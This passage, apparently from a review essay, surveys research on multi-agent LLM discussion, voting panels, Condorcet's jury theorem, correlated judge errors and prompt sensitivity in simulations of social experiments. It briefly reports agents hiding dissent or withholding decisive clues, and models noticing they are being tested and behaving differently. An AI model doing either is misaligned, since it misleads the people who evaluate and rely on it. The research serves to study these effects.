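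Li and colleagues also told some agents to argue against the others. With one such dissenter in a group of four, GPT-4.1's accuracy doubled to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. A dissenter can stop a group from agreeing too early, but can also disrupt a group that is already sharing its facts.

The most effective rules separated sharing facts from making the decision. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy rose to 73–80% for the three models tested, although nobody told the agents that their facts differed. The gain may differ in size on other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash started from 17% on these 18 tasks but had scored 55% on the full set, so either the sample was unusually hard or the test differed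 in some other way.

Similar rules help human groups. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when told to share facts before preferences, compared with 7% of groups that shared preferences first.

A program can also steer the discussion as it unfolds. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), every agent reports its probabilities for the options after each message. When the group seems too confident, a controller asks the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average to challenge the leading answer. When the discussion becomes repetitive, it asks the agent who has spoken least for a new fact. Across 12 models, this improved accuracy over fixed speaking orders and free discussion, and some groups beat agents that had all the facts from the start. The method takes a lot of computation because it checks the controller's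 choice by trying every alternative and comparing the results.

### Agents that keep their disagreement to themselves

An agent may also hold the right answer and not say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents in each round for a public answer and, in a separate query, for an answer that nobody else would see. They then modelled how a correct minority grows or shrinks. Three rates matter:

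- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that does so also adopts that answer in private.
- *γ* is how often open disagreement moves agents from a wrong answer to the right one, minus how often it does the reverse.

When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of correct agents by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

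The minority therefore grows only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, discussion can correct the group if agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If *a* rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 40%.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on a hidden profile task in which agents could post one recommendation and at most one private clue per round. Discussion helped less the further *c* was above a group's threshold. Agents hid more disagreement when told to value cohesion and less when told to answer honestly. The pattern also held on HiddenBench and a set of medical cases, but not clearly on a set of multi-step questions.

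Reasoning models hid their disagreement less than other models but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private. They also tended to share clues that supported their own choice and withhold clues that pointed to the correct answer, which is the second bias that Stasser and Titus expected in people. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model that does not reason before answering, used evidence less well but shared more of the decisive clues, and it gained more from discussion as a result. Turning off reasoning in a reasoning model also increased its gain from discussion.

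The equation does not include the clues themselves, and groups with a wrong initial majority recovered more often than it predicts. They recovered when agents shared the hidden clues. In another test on four models, forcing agents to state their private answers raised the gain only for GPT-4o mini. Agents using the other three models already said what they privately thought, so making them state their conclusions could not give the group the missing evidence.

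### Exchanging probabilities instead of facts

Agents don't have to choose which facts to mention if they report only how likely they think each answer is. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with networks of 12 and 23 agents, all running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The agents had to identify one of three films, such as *Pulp Fiction*, *Forrest Gump* and *Jurassic Park*. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a private descriptive tag, such as "crime", and updated its probabilities. It then saw its neighbours' probabilities and revised its own again.

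Firsova and colleagues compared the agents with a standard model of non-Bayesian social learning. In this model, an agent updates on its own new evidence with Bayes' rule, then combines its belief with its neighbours' by taking a weighted geometric mean. Suppose there are only two films, and an agent with odds of 4:1 on *Pulp Fiction* has one neighbour, whose odds are 1:1. With equal weights, the combined odds are √(4 × 1), or 2:1, a probability of 67%. The rule is non-Bayesian because the agent does not work out what evidence the neighbour's belief is based on, or whether they have both already counted the same evidence.

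In theory, every agent's belief will converge on the truth under four conditions. Information must be able to travel between any two agents, no single clue may be decisive, and no agent may rule out any answer at the start. For every wrong answer, at least one agent must also receive evidence that distinguishes that answer from the truth.

The experiments were designed to meet these conditions, and the agents' beliefs settled on the correct film, *Pulp Fiction*. Their beliefs also stayed close to the model's predictions, and the gap did not grow over time. This happened even in the larger network, where some tags belonged to the wrong film.

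Aggregation succeeds here, but the problem is much easier than a hidden profile. Each tag tends to favour the right film a little, so combining beliefs adds up the evidence. In the example with X, Y and Z, however, all three lean towards B, so any average of their beliefs will too. Averaging would also fail for the village leaders, because facts that matter only in combination have to reach the same agent. The leader who knows about the dam has no reason to doubt the bridge until someone mentions the river.

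The test is also limited evidence for this rule. Firsova and colleagues took the meaning of each tag from the model's own answers, so the close fit shows that the agents combined their readings consistently, not that they read the tags correctly. The researchers did not compare the rule with alternatives, such as a plain average of the probabilities. The correct answer was also the same film in both networks.

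### Private decisions and public comments

Agents can also be misled about what the others think. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 480 workplace decisions, such as whether a bank should approve an unusual transfer. Four agents with the same facts first decide in private whether to proceed, block or ask for further review. Each then sees comments attributed to the other agents that hint at a wrong option without openly recommending it. Finally, each agent makes a public decision and estimates what the others privately decided.

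Accuracy fell for all nine models. In 47% of scenarios with Qwen 2.5 7B, the most affected model, at least three of the four agents were right in private but at most one was right in public. This happened in 10% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least affected.

The agents' estimates of the others' private majority were wrong between 56% and 77% of the time. Sheshanarayana and colleagues had scripted the comments to point away from the right answer, and the prompt told agents to base their estimates only on those comments, so even an agent that read them perfectly would often be wrong. The error rate is therefore weak evidence of poor social reasoning. In a real discussion, agents would write their own comments, which would presumably be a better guide to what they think.

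The comments may also have worked as arguments rather than as signs of what the group believed. In the bank example, one comment points out that the client has supplied all the required documents. For six of the nine models, accuracy was lower after these comments than after a plain statement that most agents supported the wrong option.

Finally, the researchers showed each agent what the others had decided in private and asked again. The table shows the results for five of the models:

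| Model | Private decision | After the comments | After seeing others' private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% |

Revealing the private decisions brought accuracy back to within two points of its level before the comments for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. This does not prove that false beliefs about the group had caused the errors, because the private decisions were usually right and an agent could recover by copying them. No model did noticeably better than it had in private, since the other agents had no facts to add.

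## Voting in juries and panels of models

Voters who don't communicate cannot copy each other or talk each other into a mistake, but their votes convey only their conclusions. The members of a hidden profile group would all vote for the worse option, and counting their votes would not reveal the facts that each member lacks. Voting works well when each voter is right more often than not and the voters make mistakes on different questions.

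### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how often a majority is right. Suppose that an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two answers, and that each is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With three voters and *p* = 0.7, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

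| Voters, each right 70% of the time | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% |
| 21 | 97.4% |
| 101 | over 99.99% |

Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, separates the Condorcet jury theorem into two guarantees. If each voter's probability of being right is above 0.5, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and that likelihood approaches 1 as the group grows. Below 0.5 both guarantees reverse, and the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Extensions of the theorem don't require all voters to be equally accurate. The probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 if the voters' average accuracy is above 0.5.

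Condorcet doubted that real assemblies would meet his conditions. *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2014) opens with his warning that a very large assembly would probably combine much ignorance with much prejudice.

### When a juror should vote against the evidence

The theorem assumes that people vote as their own signal suggests, which economists call sincere voting. In 1996 Austen-Smith and Banks asked whether a juror who only wants the right verdict should do this. A vote changes the verdict only if it is pivotal, meaning that the other votes don't already settle the outcome. A careful juror should therefore consider only the case where their vote is pivotal, and ask how likely the defendant is to be guilty in that case.

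Under majority rule, a juror's vote is pivotal only when the other votes are evenly split. An even split favours neither side, so the juror may as well follow their own signal. Under unanimity, a juror can be better off voting against their signal. Suppose six jurors must all vote guilty to convict, guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and each juror has a signal that is right 70% of the time. A juror with an "innocent" signal is pivotal only if the other five vote guilty. If those five jurors each voted according to their signals, the odds of guilt are (7/3)⁵, or about 69:1. The juror's own signal lowers the odds to (7/3)⁴, or about 30:1. This is still a 97% probability of guilt, so the juror should vote guilty.

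If all six jurors follow this argument, however, they will ignore their signals and convict everyone. Five guilty votes would then carry no information, and a juror with an "innocent" signal should go back to voting innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out the equilibrium between these extremes in 1998. In this example, jurors with an "innocent" signal vote guilty 65% of the time. Each juror then votes guilty with probability 0.90 if the defendant is guilty and 0.76 if not. Five guilty votes multiply the odds of guilt by (0.90/0.76)⁵, or 7/3, which cancels one "innocent" signal and leaves the juror indifferent between the two votes.

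| Rule and behaviour | Innocents convicted | Guilty acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity of six, sincere votes | 0.1% | 88% | 56% |
| Unanimity of six, equilibrium votes | 19% | 48% | 66% |
| One juror alone | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Majority of five, sincere votes | 16% | 16% | 84% |

Strategic voting makes the unanimous jury more accurate overall, but it also leads the jury to convict far more innocent people, which the unanimity rule is meant to prevent. Six strategic jurors are also right less often than one juror alone. Adding jurors does not help, because as the jury grows, the share of innocent defendants convicted approaches 23% and the share of guilty defendants acquitted approaches 47%.

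Requiring a unanimous vote to convict can keep large juries from reaching the truth when jurors' signals have limited strength. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) restates this result in a more general form. Large juries reach the truth under mild conditions when conviction requires a fixed proportion of guilty votes. Under unanimity, they do so only if a juror can occasionally receive almost conclusive evidence of innocence. A signal that is never more than 70% reliable doesn't meet that condition.

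Having jurors vote in turn need not change these results. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* quotes theoretical work showing that a strategic juror gains nothing usable from seeing earlier votes, because the juror already votes as if those votes had made their own vote decisive.

### What human juries do

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested these predictions with juries of three and six people. Çelebi and Penczynski, in *Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions*, later ran a similar experiment under the unanimity rule with 96 people in Mannheim. Two subjects played each juror together, and their messages to each other showed how they reasoned. Each pair saw a ball drawn from an urn, and the ball matched the true state two times in three. A correct verdict paid €2 and a wrong one paid 20 cents.

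| | Three jurors | Six jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty votes on "innocent" signals, theory | 32% | 66% |
| Guilty votes on "innocent" signals, Çelebi and Penczynski | 32% | 36% |
| Innocents convicted, theory | 16% | 21% |
| Innocents convicted, Çelebi and Penczynski | 16% | 2% |
| Innocents convicted, Guarnaschelli and colleagues | 19% | 3% |

The theoretical figures assume signals that are right two times in three. The theory predicts the results well for three jurors. Sincere voting would convict only about 4% of innocents, which means that many people in Guarnaschelli and colleagues' small juries must have voted against an "innocent" signal. The theory predicts more wrongful convictions with six jurors, but both experiments found far fewer than predicted.

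A moderate shortfall in strategic voting is enough to cause this, because a conviction needs six guilty votes. If jurors vote guilty on 36% of "innocent" signals, as they did in Mannheim, each votes to convict an innocent defendant about 57% of the time, and all six do so about 4% of the time. At the theoretical rate of 66%, all six would convict an innocent defendant 21% of the time. The shortfall helps guilty defendants even more, since about 76% of them would go free, compared with 52% in theory.

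Çelebi and Penczynski sorted the messages by depth of reasoning. About half showed sincere voting, along the lines of "the urn is most likely the colour I drew". Another 29% showed the strategic step, and 21% showed no real reasoning. People who took the strategic step voted guilty on an "innocent" signal more than 90% of the time. Fewer people took it in larger juries, even though the theory calls for more strategic voting there. Elbittar and colleagues cite other work suggesting that people find it particularly hard to reason as if their vote were pivotal.

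### No jury of models yet

No study appears to have run the jury experiment with language models. The closest is a master's thesis by Hutschemaekers (2024), which reran a laboratory voting game called "Flip a Coin or Vote" with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project that was worth a different amount to each player, and GPT-4o reported its valuation truthfully more often than people did. The game differs from the jury experiment because the players were reconciling preferences rather than trying to find a hidden truth.

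*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 small elections in which a model is given its own ranking of the candidates and the other four ballots. Suppose the model ranks A first, B second and C third, while two of the others vote for B and two for C, and C wins ties. A sincere vote for A elects C, whereas a vote for B elects B, which the model prefers. A program that tries every possible ballot finds an opportunity to gain from an insincere vote in half of the elections. A ballot chosen at random would exploit 22% of these opportunities. The paper reports the design and some reference scores, but no results from models.

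A perfect score on this benchmark would be little evidence of how models would vote on a jury, because the model can see the other ballots. It does not have to infer anything from the possibility that its own vote decides the outcome. Most teams failed at a similar inference in Galanis's hardest market, where a trader had to work out what someone else's inaction implied. Copies of one model would also have difficulty because the equilibrium requires jurors with the same signal to vote differently some of the time. If six copies all reasoned their way to "guilty", they would convict every defendant.

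The experiment would be cheap to run. An experimenter could hold the "innocent" signal fixed, switch the voting rule from majority to unanimity, and see whether the vote changes.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

There is much more evidence on sincere votes, because developers often ask a panel of models to grade an answer and then take the majority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested such a panel, whose nine judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read two statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had given.

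The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. If they had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. The 94% is higher than the 90% in Condorcet's table because there are three possible answers, so wrong votes tend to split.

The cause is error correlation, the degree to which the judges are wrong on the same questions. Kohli marked each judge's answers to 1,000 questions as right or wrong and calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.391, on a scale where independent judges would score 0 and judges who always erred together would score 1. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent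 judges who agreed would almost certainly be right.

The effective number of votes converts the correlation into a number of independent voters. If *n* votes have an average correlation of *r*, their mean varies as much as the mean of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. For the panel this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 9/4.13, which is 2.18. The formula also shows how little more judges would add. Five judges already provide 1.95 effective votes, and no number of judges with this correlation could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Giving the more accurate judges greater weight does not get around the problem either. The weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the independent prediction.

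The pattern held on two more sets of questions. One uses the same kind of task, and the other involves choosing which of two explanations fits a story better.

| | Original set | Same task, new source | Choosing an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best judge's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
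| Shortfall from independent voting, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, since Kohli identified that judge from the same questions. Someone who does not know which model is best would do 4.5 points better on average with the original panel than with a judge picked at random. On the second set, though, the best judge's lead of 6.5 points is too large to explain by chance.

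Some of the shared mistakes may not be mistakes. Kohli drew a third of the questions from those on which the annotators disagreed most, and counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with the human majority. If the models all apply the label "contradicts" slightly more broadly than people do, they will appear to err together. There is some evidence of this, since wrong verdicts of "contradiction" made up 51% of the confusions on questions that every judge missed. But a panel choosing the better of two chatbot responses also had only 2.0 effective votes, so the way people label statements cannot be the whole explanation.

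Kohli estimates that human annotators have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sets. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is partly due to defining the correct answer as the one most people gave, which makes it impossible for most people to be wrong together.

### Asking one model several times

A simpler way to form a panel is to ask the same model repeatedly at a temperature above zero. Whether this helps depends on whether the model's errors vary from one answer to the next. If the model has a 70% chance of getting each question right on every attempt, the majority of nine independent answers will be right about 90% of the time. If it instead gets the same 70% of questions right every time and the rest wrong, the majority will be right 70% of the time, however many answers are sampled.

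Jurors sampled from the same model often make the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and sampled each model up to five times. Error correlations between samples were 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. A single sample from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a jury of three samples and 48.2% for a jury of five.

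Those three figures illustrate the problem less well than they seem to. This model is right less than half the time, so independent votes should make its juries worse as they grow, lowering accuracy to 43% with five jurors. The gain is also only about eight questions out of 419. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence with their predictions for all their single-model juries. The predictions that assumed independent votes typically missed by 8 to 9 percentage points. When they let the chance of a right answer vary between questions by an amount that matched the measured correlation, the typical miss fell below one point. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent votes would have done.

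Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the same thing on a larger scale. They had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items: claims to check against evidence, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers that might be popular misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, giving 174,384 votes in total. The majority of three votes from one model was hardly better than a single vote.

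They describe correlation with a model in which every agent gives each item a hidden score, partly shared with the other agents and partly its own. If *ρ* is the correlation between the scores and each agent is right with probability *p*, the error of an unlimited majority does not shrink to zero but to

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For open models from different families, *ρ* averaged about 0.6. For agents that are right 70% of the time, this corresponds to an error correlation of 0.39, almost the same as Kohli's. Putting *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.6 into the formula gives an error of 25%. A panel of any size would therefore be right at most 75% of the time, where Condorcet's table promises near certainty.

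Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to lower the correlation between their errors. After controlling for capability and type of task, Li and Hai could not tell whether two models from the same family shared more errors on bad items than two models from different families. Someone assembling a panel would do better to measure which models err together than to choose them by company.

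Correlation also affects where extra checking helps. If nine judges split seven to two, replacing one vote cannot change the result. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) confirms on three sets of programming problems that replacing a single vote improved a panel only when that vote was pivotal, and it recommends replacing votes only in those cases. It also reports that some simpler policies, including relying on a single judge, did even better.

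### How many approvals to require

A majority is the natural threshold when the two kinds of error are equally bad. They often are not. Accepting a program with a security flaw can cost far more than sending a good one back for another look. Li and Hai measure the loss from a rule that accepts an item when at least *k* of *n* agents approve it as

loss = P(reject a good item) + *κ* × P(accept a bad item)

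The weight *κ* combines how common bad items are with how serious it is to accept one. At *κ* = 4, accepting a bad item counts four times as much as rejecting a good one.

Suppose that five agents each approve 80% of good items and 25% of bad ones. If they err independently, the losses are as follows:

| Approvals required | Good items rejected | Bad items accepted | Loss at *κ* = 1 | Loss at *κ* = 4 |
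|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A simple majority is best when the two kinds of error are equally harmful, and requiring four approvals is best when accepting a bad item is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

Now suppose that the agents share a blind spot for bad items. On 60% of bad items, all five agents give the same verdict, which is still "approve" a quarter of the time. They vote independently on the rest and on all good items. Each agent is as accurate as before, but 15% of bad items now receive five approvals because of the blind spot alone, so they pass at any threshold. Raising the requirement from three approvals to four still rejects many more good items, but it now keeps out only another 3.5% of bad items instead of another 8.8%. At *κ*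 = 4 the loss is 0.82 with three approvals and 0.89 with four, so the best threshold moves back to three.

In this example unanimity becomes a warning sign. Exactly four approvals are 70 times as likely for a good item as for a bad one, while five approvals are only about twice as likely. Li and Hai show that the same thing can happen in their own model when errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. (The example exaggerates the effect, because agents with a blind spot never split four to one.)

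To test how much this matters in practice, they estimated each model's error rates and correlations from half of the items, chose thresholds, and tested them on the other half. They did this for panels of three to nine agents and for values of *κ* from 0.25 to 4. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 with a simple majority, 52.50 with a threshold chosen by cost assuming independent errors, and 50.77 when the threshold also took the measured correlations into account.

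About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering the costs. Including the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but made a much smaller difference to the loss, presumably because neighbouring thresholds often perform about equally well. The correlations matter more for estimating a panel's reliability. Across all the thresholds tested, predictions that included them explained 97% of the variation in actual losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence.

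Both methods need items with known answers. Li and Hai drew their test items from the same four collections as their estimation items. Correlations measured on textbook programming exercises may not hold for the code a company wants to review.

### Letting voters abstain

An uninformed voter can make a group's decision worse by voting. Suppose one member of a committee is right 90% of the time and the other two are guessing. The majority will be right 70% of the time if all three vote, but the committee will be right 90% of the time if the two guessers abstain. Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse in 1996. An uninformed vote matters only when it might overturn an informed one, so an uninformed voter should abstain.

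Elbittar and colleagues ran voting experiments with committees of three and seven students in Mexico City. Members could pay for a signal before voting, at a cost that varied from person to person, and anyone could abstain. In theory, members who did not buy a signal should abstain under majority rule. Many voted anyway, and those who tended to vote uninformed were also less likely to buy a signal. The researchers explain this by assuming that some people trust their hunches, and they estimate that such people made up about 40% of the subjects in three of the four versions of the experiment.

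Language models may have a similar habit for a different reason. Karge cites OpenAI research arguing that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". He proposes a voting procedure that lets agents abstain. Each agent first answers a series of practice questions and is told after each one whether it was right. Its running estimate of its own accuracy is a beta distribution, a curve over accuracies from 0 to 1 that narrows as results come in. The agent's confidence is the probability, according to this curve, that its accuracy is above 0.5. It votes on the final question only if its confidence exceeds a set threshold.

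An agent that starts with no information about its accuracy and gets three of five practice questions right has a confidence of 0.66. It votes if the threshold is 0.5 and abstains if the threshold is 0.75.

This procedure can make the majority reliable in a group where Condorcet's theorem predicts it will be wrong. If half of the agents are right 60% of the time and the other half 30%, the average is 45%, and the majority in a large group will almost always be wrong. After enough practice, nearly all of the weaker agents will abstain and the majority will almost always be right. Karge proves that the probability of a correct decision approaches 1 as such a group grows, and gives a lower bound for finite groups. The only other support comes from computer simulations. Nobody has yet tested the procedure on language models, which the paper discusses only as a possible application.

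The effect of abstention on a group's accuracy depends on why voters abstain. In *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025), voters abstain when they think their vote is unlikely to affect the result, and those who do vote follow their signals. Under some assumptions about how voters judge their influence, a substantial share of them keep voting, but the group never becomes certain to choose the better option, however large it is.

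Karge's proof also assumes that agents err independently, but panels of current models do not. Abstention could help with shared errors if models recognised the particular questions they were likely to get wrong. In this procedure, however, an agent uses its overall record to decide whether to vote, before it sees the final question. Kohli's nine judges were each correct about two-thirds of the time, so after enough practice they would all have voted, including on the 51 questions they all got wrong.

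## How far the results depend on the prompt, the model and the human comparison

An experimenter can control which clues each participant sees, but not what was in a model's training data. The urn game, the dirty-faces puzzle and the hidden profile all appear in published papers along with their results. A model that has memorized how people behaved might reproduce that behavior, and one that has memorized the theory might play better than it could by reasoning alone.

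### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) looked for signs of such memories in five classic psychology experiments. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after several actors have given the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors about 37% of the time.

Bose scripted the actors' answers and varied two things. The prompt either named the experiment or described a routine group task, and the model compared either lines or invented strings of symbols, which it was unlikely to have seen in training. The table shows how often two of the three models gave the group's wrong answer:

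| | Routine task | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, lines | 0% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120B, invented symbols | 0% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, lines | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, invented symbols | 0% | 0% |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the right answer and then gave the wrong one. Llama 3.3 70B conformed only when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as someone who values group harmony. Under that prompt, it gave the wrong answer 46% of the time when the task used lines but only 4% when it used symbols, as one would expect if it was recalling the original experiment. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed almost as often with symbols (86%) as with lines (97%), so memory of the line task cannot fully explain the conformity.

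The name may also have worked as an instruction, since mentioning a "conformity experiment" in the prompt suggests that the model should conform. Giving the model a wrong name would help to separate the two explanations, but Bose did not try this. The other four experiments gave mixed results. Naming the experiment produced a framing effect, but nothing Bose tried produced a sunk cost effect.

A related problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model notices that it is being tested and behaves differently. Henning and colleagues' prompt introduced each trader as a subject in an experiment, so their models almost certainly knew they were being tested. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that leading models immediately recognised the purpose of a herding study whose prompt listed how many peers had chosen each answer. Herding decreased when a live discussion replaced the list, but the discussion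 both hid the study's purpose and made the majority harder to see, so either change could explain the decrease.

### Making the remembered answer wrong

Another way to test for memory is to change the rules so that the familiar behaviour is no longer a good strategy. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with the ultimatum game and 12 open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Normally a refusal leaves both players with nothing, yet people tend to refuse offers below about a third of the sum. In the altered version, the sum was 100 points and a player who refused an offer got 40, so a player should refuse any offer below 40.

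Only the set's one reasoning model switched from refusing to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted offers of 33 and 37, which put its threshold near the human one. Other failures were unrelated to memory. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

Whether a model could name the game did not predict how it played. So asking models whether they recognise an experiment, as Saxena and colleagues did with their forecasting market, is a weak check for contamination (the test or its results being in the training data).

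The urn game would be easy to alter in the same way. Suppose the first two players each draw a ball that is right two times in three, and both guess A. The third player's ball is right nine times in ten and points to B. Her ball lowers the odds on A from 4:1 to 4:9, so she should guess B. A model that had only memorised the textbook answer would copy the first two players and guess A.

### Buyers who learn from a queue

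Kremer and Debo's 2016 experiment shows how much a result can depend on the prompt. Four people decide in turn whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Everyone starts with $4, and waiting costs a buyer $1 a week. The wait is one week plus another for each person who has already bought. In one condition, nobody knows the product's value. In the other, each person has a 50% chance of knowing it, so the length of the queue is a clue for those who don't.

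Suppose an uninformed buyer knows that one person came before, and that uninformed people buy half of the time. If nobody knows the value, the product is worth $1.75 on average, which justifies a one-week wait but not a two-week wait. If the first person may have known the value, an empty queue lowers the chance of a good product to 25% and the average value to $0.88, so even one week is too long. A purchase by the first person raises the chance to 75% and the average value to $2.63, which makes a two-week wait worthwhile.

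In the original study and two replications, when some human buyers were informed, the uninformed ones bought less often if there was no queue, and longer waits deterred them less.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave this task and eight other management experiments to 11 models, none of them reasoning models. The queue experiment was the only one that no model fully reproduced. Three models passed only the test for an empty queue, and four passed only the test for longer waits. With an empty queue, GPT-4's purchase rate fell from 100% to 12% when others might be informed, but it rarely bought once a queue had formed. Qwen2.5 32B nearly always bought when there was no queue. At a three-week wait, its purchase rate rose from 1% to 51% when others might be informed.

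Some groups failed because the informed buyers gave poor signals. Llama 3.2 3B made the right choice only 39% of the time when it knew the product's value, so even a perfect reasoner could have learned little from its queues.

The pass marks are a rough guide. DeepSeek-V3 failed the second test even though its purchases at three weeks rose from 0.7% to 89%. Zhang and colleagues also required a p-value below 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 1% of the time. One of the human replications had a p-value of 0.021 on the second test, so its participants would have failed by this standard too.

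### What the extra instructions changed

In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) ran the queue with GPT-4o and three prompts. The table gives coefficients from a probit regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no choices. The human pattern is a negative coefficient in the first column and a positive one in the second.

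| | Effect of informed buyers when there is no queue | Effect of informed buyers on the response to longer waits |
|---|---|---|
| People, original study | −1.14 | 0.85 |
| People, two replications | −0.84, −1.09 | 0.22, 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, original instructions | 0.59 | −0.97 |
| GPT-4o, both conditions described | −0.77 | No purchases beyond one week |
| GPT-4o, advice on reasoning added | −0.42 | 1.60 |

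With the original instructions, GPT-4o calculated the average value of $1.75 and ignored the information in the queue. When the instructions described both conditions, GPT-4o showed the first effect, but apparently for the wrong reason. According to its written reasoning, it became more cautious because others might know more, not because it read an empty queue as bad news.

The third prompt also advised the model to start with a belief, "consider what the observable cue suggests" and update the belief, which is close to telling it to learn from the queue. GPT-4o can evidently make the inference with that help, but its failure under the original instructions is probably a better guide to what it would do on its own.

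Kong and colleagues tried three newer models, and none of them reproduced the human result from the original instructions either. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reproduced it once the prompt described both conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so only when it was also given the advice.

Kong and colleagues argue that memory of the published study cannot explain the successes, because the same model failed with the original instructions. But the added text could have helped the models recall the study, because it laid out the experimental design and labelled the conditions Q00 and Q50, as researchers do when they discuss the study.

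### Changes that add no information

A model's behaviour can depend on the order of the options as well as the content of the prompt. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Effects this large were the exception. Rearranging the same information changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changing the content, for example by giving agents a selfish persona, did so in 56 of 111. Swapping the colours in Hansen and Lee's experiment also changed the results, although the swap had no bearing on the right decision.

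The order in which a prompt lists options can also make agents appear to coordinate. In Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game, 24 agents met in pairs and chose from a list of ten names, which all of them saw in the same order. With five of the models, both agents in each of the first 20 pairs chose the first name on the list. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, groups of these models still agreed in the end, but they needed 75 to 129 meetings, up from 50 or fewer.

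These results are a reason to repeat aggregation experiments with several prompts. Differences in instructions may also help explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet priced shares much less accurately in Ouyang and Sui's market than in Henning and colleagues' market.

### Knowing an effect without reproducing it

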